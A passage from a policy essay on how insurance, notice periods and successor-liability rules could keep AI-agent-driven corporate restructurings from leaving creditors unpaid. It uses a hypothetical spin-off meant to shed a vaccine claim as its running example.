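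Insurance could cover more of the claim without tying up as much cash, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent. But if one faulty model runs a thousand insured companies, they may all claim in the same week, so insurers might charge a lot or refuse cover. Policies also usually exclude deliberate harm, and it isn't clear how an insurer would apply that exclusion to an agent.

Notice periods have a precedent in American "bulk sales" laws, which made the buyer of a shop's entire stock warn the seller's creditors, typically ten days in advance, so that the owner couldn't sell everything and disappear with the money. Most states repealed these laws after 1989, when the bodies that draft uniform commercial law concluded that the laws were no longer worth the trouble they caused honest businesses. Creditors could by then check a company's finances more easily and pursue it across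 state lines. Agents that can empty a company of its assets in minutes bring back some of the risk that creditors will find out too late.

A 30-day notice for every restructuring would remove most of the advantage of restructuring quickly, and a failing company that needs a buyer within days could collapse while it waits. Notice also wouldn't help people who don't yet know they have been harmed, such as a patient who received a spoiled vaccine and may fall ill a year later.

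Lawmakers could instead require notice only for restructurings that cut off a debt. A company could split at once if every successor stayed liable for the old debts up to the value of what it received, as in the European rule. Lenders to the new companies would charge more, because they might lose money over something that happened before the split. Alder could still spin off Alder Cold in an afternoon, but it would need a month and a letter to the manufacturer to get rid of the vaccine claim.
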